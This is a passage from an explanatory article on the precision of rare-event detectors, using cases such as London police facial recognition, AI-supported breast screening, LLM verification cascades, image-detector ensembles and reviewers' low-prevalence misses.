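The false-alert rate per face is the same in all three rows, yet nearly all the alerts were right in the first two and none in the third. This rate divides false alerts by everyone who walked past, but the share of alerts that are false also depends on how many of those people were on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police got a true alert for about every 1,700 faces, and the British Transport Police got none. Carter (2026) reports in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* that by the end of the trial, the British Transport Police had scanned more than half a million faces, with still only one false positive and no arrests. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, half a million faces would produce one or two false alerts, so the software probably worked as well at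 the stations as in the streets. There may have been no true alerts because the watchlist was much shorter or because few people on it used those stations.

A police force can therefore truthfully advertise a tiny false-alert rate while most of its alerts are wrong. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises keeping the rate per face at 0.1% or less in most scenarios. At 0.1%, the 4.1 million faces seen in 2026 would have produced about 4,100 false alerts alongside the 2,400 true ones, a precision of 37%. The Metropolitan Police's actual rate is about 300 times lower than 0.1%. Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* says that false alerts outnumbered true ones every year from 2017 to 2020, and that true alerts have outnumbered false ones every year since 2022.

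The 99.5% precision in London depends on the police's own judgement of which alerts were true. The 2026 record includes about 40 alerts that the force counts as true but "unconfirmed", and a few that it doesn't classify. If all of these were false, precision would be about 98%. Precision also doesn't measure how useful the true alerts were. In the year to September 2025, 2,067 true alerts led to 962 arrests.

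The recall is unknown because the police can't count the people on the watchlist who passed the cameras without raising an alert. A high threshold keeps false alerts rare, but it also misses more people on the watchlist. A longer watchlist gives each innocent passer-by more chances of resembling somebody on it. The system makes about 18,000 comparisons for each face, so the 13 false alerts in 2026 came from more than 70 billion comparisons, or about one in 5.6 billion.

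Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The police called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Ten cases are few, but if everyone scanned were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, the chance of eight or more of the ten being Black would be below 5% unless about half the people scanned were Black. In the 2021 census, 13.5% of London's population was Black. The share may well be higher in the streets where the police use the cameras, but it would have to be nearly four times as high to reach half. The watchlist could also contribute, since passers-by are more likely to be mistaken for people who look like them.

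### Breast screening with AI support

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two ways of reading mammograms. In one group, AI software scored each scan for cancer risk and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 how many women the clinics called back, and Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial also followed the women until their next screening was due, to count cancers that the screening had missed, so it has measured counts for recall, false positives and prevalence, which the other four cases lack.

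| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Precision | 30% | 26% |

Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, so about 70% of the alerts were false even with AI support. Screening programmes accept this because an alert leads only to further scans and, if these look suspicious, a biopsy. Most of the women without cancer get the all-clear after days or weeks of worry, whereas a missed cancer can be fatal. Precision in both groups was also several times the 4.4% of the American programme described earlier. That programme called back 12% of patients, compared with about 2% in Sweden.

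The difference in recall is somewhat uncertain. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, but 420 were found in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain part of the gap. AI-supported reading probably also found some cancers that would have gone undetected through the end of follow-up without AI. If so, radiologists without AI caught fewer than 73.8% of the cancers present. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, though, and finding those has no benefit. Cancers found between screenings, which are often more dangerous, were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

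The AI group had 83 more women called back than the other group and 76 more cancers found, so the extra alerts were highly precise. The false-positive rate hardly changed, and all of the gain in precision came from higher recall.

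## How can operators raise the precision of alerts?

Higher recall raised precision in the Swedish trial, but it helps little when events are very rare. At a prevalence of 0.01% and a false-positive rate of 0.01, increasing recall from 0.90 to 1 raises precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Operators who can't get a better detector can check its alerts a second time, screen a group in which positives are more common, or raise the threshold. Each of these options misses some positives.

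### Checking alerts twice

Operators can raise precision by running a second check on the cases a detector flags and acting only on those that both flag. If the two checks err independently, their recalls multiply and so do their false-positive rates. Their likelihood ratios therefore multiply too, which is the odds form of Bayes' rule applied twice. Two checks with R = 0.90 and f = 0.01 have a combined recall of 0.81 and a combined f of 0.0001. At a prevalence of 0.01%, precision rises from 0.9% to 45%. Among a million cases with 100 positives, the operator reviews 181 alerts instead of about 10,100, but misses 19 positives instead of 10.

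The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the two checks make errors independently. The second check flags 1% of all negatives, but it runs only on cases the detector has already flagged, and it may well flag a larger share of the negatives among them. The next table keeps the combined recall at 0.81 and varies the share of the detector's false alerts that the second check also flags.

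| Share of false alerts let through | False alerts per million cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 45% |
| 5% | 500 | 14% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.8% |

In the 20% row, the correlation between the false positives of the two checks is only 0.19, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, but it removes nine tenths of the gain. An operator should therefore measure the second check's false-positive rate on the detector's own false alerts. This takes little work for a rare event, because nearly every alert in a random sample will be false.

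*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of language models that test computer systems for weaknesses, recommends a second check that differs meaningfully from the first, such as a model from another company, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule. A second prompt to the same model isn't enough, because the two prompts tend to fail on the same inputs.

Switching to another company's model may not be enough either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the design-effect formula used earlier for messages from one user, nine such models are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions.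 When they agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9% of the time, although nine independent models of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

The models got about a third of these hard questions wrong, so the correlation could be different for a detector that errs on 1% of negatives. Still, checking alerts against a different kind of evidence, as the two-stage citation checker described above does, looks safer than checking them with a different model.

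A second check can also be too weak to help much. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, used a language model to review the findings of a program that scans websites for security holes. The published rates imply that the scanner made 70 correct findings and 21 false ones. With the best prompt, the model removed 10 false findings but also 16 correct ones. It kept 77% of the correct findings and 52% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Precision rose from 77% to 83%.

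Results were worse when the model gave one verdict for each group of related findings, which is how the scanner reports them. Rejecting a group discards every finding in it, so the model removed 25 correct findings along with nine false ones. Sun and colleagues got the better result by resending each web request and judging each response separately.

Operators usually run the checks that need the least computing time first. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test run of a security system that received 422,509 events a day. Simple detectors picked out 4,732 signals, and the system merged these into 85 alerts for a language model to judge, while 21 rare and severe signals went straight to the analysts. The analysts saw 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three were false. The model took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert, while the detectors took 11 millionths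 of a second per event, so the model would have been far too slow to read every event. However, the model never received the events that the detectors missed.

### When an ensemble does worse than one of its members

An operator can also run all the detectors on every case and combine their scores, rather than running them one after another. The simplest rule raises an alert if any detector does, which improves recall but includes every detector's false positives. With two independent detectors, each at R = 0.90 and f = 0.01, recall is 0.99 and the false-positive rate is nearly 0.02, so precision at low prevalence almost halves compared with a single detector.

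More careful combinations can also fail. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built an ensemble to detect AI-generated images. Three public detectors gave five scores per image, and 100 small decision trees, trained on 67,231 other images, combined the scores into one probability. Singh and colleagues tested the ensemble on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 generated faces, with the usual threshold of 0.5.

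| | Best single detector | Ensemble | Ensemble retrained on similar faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 94.7% | 98.1% |
| Recall | 0.901 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| False-positive rate | 0.007 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| Precision if 1% of images are generated | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The ensemble and its best member were equally accurate on the balanced set, but the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times the member's. The member's rate is uncertain because it is based on only seven false positives. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval for that rate, though, the member's precision at 1% prevalence would be at least 0.39.

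The main reason for the failure is that the trees had learned to weigh the detectors on different images. The best detector had been trained on output from a similar kind of image generator and was nearly perfect on these faces, so adding the weaker detectors' scores could only make the results worse. One of the weaker detectors wrongly flagged 396 of the 1,000 photographs, and a rule that took the highest of the five scores wrongly flagged all 396 too.

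Retraining the trees on similar faces gave the ensemble better accuracy and AUROC than its best member. Its precision, calculated from the published rates, would still have been lower at 1% prevalence with the threshold at 0.5 (last row of the table). A stricter threshold might well reverse that.

Missing scores caused a different kind of false alert. When Singh and colleagues submitted a single-pixel image, four of the five scores failed and the remaining detector rated the image as almost certainly real, yet the ensemble put the probability that it was AI-generated at 99.85%. No training image had missing scores recorded in the way the trees expected, so the trees treated missing data as strong evidence of a fake. Requiring scores from at least two types of detector would have stopped this alert without retraining.

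The rates in the table are unlikely to hold for images from other sources. The photographs and the generated faces had different compression settings, and that difference alone would separate the two classes. On 80 screenshots from another source, neither the ensemble nor any of its members did reliably better than guessing.

### Screening a narrower group

An operator can also raise precision by lowering k, the number of negatives per positive. Suppose 100 people in a million have a disease, and 80 of them belong to a high-risk group of 100,000. Testing only that group raises prevalence from 0.01% to 0.08%. For a test with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, precision rises from 0.9% to 6.7%.

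Choosing the group is a check with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of about 10%. Its likelihood ratio is 8, which multiplies the test's likelihood ratio. It has the same weakness, because the test's errors may not be independent of group membership. If people in the group resemble patients more than other people do, as in the referral example, the test's false-positive rate will be higher within the group. If that rate were 3%, precision would be 2.3%.

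The 20 patients outside the group remain undetected and don't appear in the programme's records. Recall calculated from those records would be 0.90, but recall for the whole population is 0.72. If the operator later uses the programme's results to decide who is at high risk, the group will seem to contain every known patient. As with a detector's unflagged cases, the operator would need to test a very large random sample from outside the group to find the missed patients.

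### Pooling evidence over a session or user

A detector may be much better at identifying users who are planning something harmful from 25 messages than from one. Suppose its scores for harmful users' messages are on average one standard deviation higher than for harmless users' messages. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would catch 0.3% of harmful users from one message each. If the errors are independent, averaging the scores of 25 messages per user reduces the random variation to a fifth, which widens the gap to five standard deviations and would raise recall to 90% at the same false-positive rate.

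A harmless user's scores usually err in the same direction, though, as with the novelist who writes about murder. If the correlation between one user's errors is 0.2, the 25 messages are equivalent to only 4.3 independent ones, and recall is 5%. More messages hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.2 = 5 independent ones, which would give a recall of 7%. An operator gains more from other kinds of evidence, such as the age of the account or the files the user uploads.

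The calculation also assumes that every message from a harmful user carries some signal. Averaging scores works poorly when a user sends one harmful message among a thousand ordinary ones, because the ordinary ones dilute it. Raising an alert on any single high score avoids this, but false positives then accumulate as users send more messages, as in the earlier example.

### Setting the threshold by an alert budget

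A team that can review 200 alerts a day can set its threshold by scoring a recent day's cases and taking the 200th-highest score. This requires no labels, but without them the team can't tell how many positives fall below the threshold.

The next table shows the trade-off for the earlier model in which scores follow two bell curves 3.61 standard deviations apart. There are a million cases a day, 100 of them positive.

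| Alerts per day | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.0003% | 87% |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.002% | 61% |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.015% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.09% | 7% |
| 10,100 | 0.90 | 1% | 0.9% |

The right row depends on how long an alert takes to check. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at Tencent, reports that inspecting one alarm from a bug-finding program takes 10 to 20 minutes. At that speed, checking 200 alerts a day would take four to eight people and still miss half of the positives.

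The last column is the *precision among the top-ranked cases*, which researchers usually report for a fixed number such as the top 50. It suits teams that can review a fixed number of cases, but its maximum depends on the number of positives. With 100 positives, even a perfect detector can't have a precision above 50% in the top 200. This measure also depends on the size of the pool. If the team above received two million cases a day at the same prevalence and still reviewed 50, precision would rise from 61% to about 82%, while recall would fall from 31% to about 20%. Precision among the top 50 of a small test set is therefore a poor guide to precision among the top 50 of a day's traffic.

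Staff may also demand a minimum precision. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025), in *Partial VOROS*, cite a survey of critical-care doctors in South Korea whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of a warning system's alarms should be right. Hospitals worry about *alarm fatigue*, in which staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore all of them. Ratigan and colleagues draw both limits as straight lines on the ROC plot. With P positives and kP negatives, a minimum precision p and a maximum of B alerts require

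R ≥ k·f × p/(1 − p) and R ≤ B/P − k·f.

A detector is usable only if its ROC curve passes through the region between the two lines. One proposal is to compare detectors by expected cost within that region alone. In the example, a team with time for 200 alerts and a minimum precision of 28.5% would have to stop at about 165, with a recall of 0.47, because further alerts would lower precision below the minimum.

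Setting the minimum precision very high can make a detector miss most of the rare events. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, trained a detector on artificial transactions, about 0.1% of which were money laundering, and chose a threshold to give a precision of about 90%. On 1.43 million later transactions, the detector raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. At that prevalence there must have been about 1,400 laundering transactions, so recall was 4% to 5%. Combining the detector's scores with those of several other detectors reduced the alerts to 65, of which 59 were correct.

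A threshold that keeps false alerts within the limit today may not do so next month. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), which forecasts rare episodes in financial markets, sets its threshold on one period to allow a chosen number of false alerts, then applies it unchanged to a later period. It warns that the actual number may not match the target because the scores are distributed differently in the two periods. False alerts can also come in bursts. Pollanen points out that a large gathering or a change of season can affect many people's data at once.

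A team can avoid overload by reviewing the 200 highest-scoring cases each day, whatever their scores. On a quiet day it reads alerts it would normally ignore, and on a day with 500 real attacks it misses at least 300. A fixed threshold with an agreed plan for calling in extra reviewers is probably better for events that come in waves.

### Reviewers miss more when positives are rare

A person usually reviews each alert, and people's error rates depend on prevalence. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a target, much as airport staff search bags. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

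Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that the volunteers often saw the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They repeated the experiment with 20 people, half of whom could take back their previous answer. When 2% of pictures contained a target, people who could correct themselves missed 10% of the targets, and the others missed 31%. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect explained cancers missed by radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

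A later study suggests that radiologists are affected too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, which kept the prevalence at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, they missed 12%. The false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the study, though that difference could be chance. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, so the comparison isn't clean, but raising the cancer rate in a real clinic to 50% would have been impractical.

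Radiologists therefore seem to behave like a detector whose threshold rises as positives get rarer. This matters for two-stage checking, because a reviewer's recall depends on the precision of the alerts they receive. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of positives when 1% of alerts are correct, and 12% when about half are. If they check the alerts of a single detector with R = 0.90 and f = 0.01 at a prevalence of 0.01%, the overall recall is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. Adding an independent automatic check with the same R and f before the reviewers raises it to 0.81 × 0.88 = 0.71. The extra check loses nine of every 100 positives, but overall recall rises because reviewers miss fewer of those that remain. Nobody seems to have tested this, and in the earlier study of login alarms, volunteers had similar median recall whether 50% or 14% of the alarms were real.

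The effect is probably stronger for the rarest targets. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Most attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have failed, including forced delays and eye trackers that show people which areas they haven't looked at. Adding known targets works better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the pictures. Mixing in 50 extra trials with feedback, many or all of them containing a T, improved detection in the real trials without more false alarms. But when there were two kinds of target, people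 improved mostly on the kind that appeared more often in the extra trials. Airports in many countries already project fake weapons into X-ray images of bags to train and monitor screeners. These results suggest that this would help screeners find real weapons only if they look like the fake ones.

### A field experiment on labelling blood cells

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested remedies on a commercial app where people label medical images for prizes of up to $30. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells in images were *blasts*, which are cancerous. Two thirds of the images needed labels, and 20% of those were blasts. The other third had known answers, and participants got feedback on them.

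Epping and colleagues randomly assigned the app's users to four groups, which differed in the share of blasts among the images with feedback (20% or 50%) and in how users answered (yes or no, or a probability). Individuals who saw 20% blasts in the feedback images missed roughly 35% to 40% of blasts and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of healthy cells. Those who saw 50% missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, although the images that needed labels were the same.

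Combining several people's answers didn't remove the bias. With 20% blasts in the feedback images, labels that combined nine yes/no answers still missed 28% of blasts. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51% of blasts at a prevalence of 10%, and majority votes of seven people missed even more. A majority vote increases errors when the typical voter is wrong more often than right.

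The most effective remedy was to correct the averaged probabilities. The average of nine people's estimates was systematically too low; about three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to fit a correction that multiplies the log odds by one constant and adds another, then applied it to the other images. With both individual and group corrections, the labels missed about 9% of blasts and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy cells. Correcting only the individual answers raised the share of missed blasts to about 55%.

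The benefit carried over to image classifiers trained on the labels. When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, classifiers trained on the corrected labels missed the fewest blasts, while those trained on yes/no labels missed 24%.

A prevalence of 20% is high for a rare event, and precision falls sharply at lower prevalence even if the error rates stay the same. With a recall of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.03, the labels have a precision of 88% at 20% prevalence, 23% at 1% and 3% at 0.1%. Feedback with 50% blasts reduces misses by making people more likely to say yes, which also raises false alarms. Below 1% prevalence, even a small rise in false alarms can outweigh the gain in recall. A company labelling very rare events could use such feedback to reduce misses in a first pass, then have other people check every case labelled positive.
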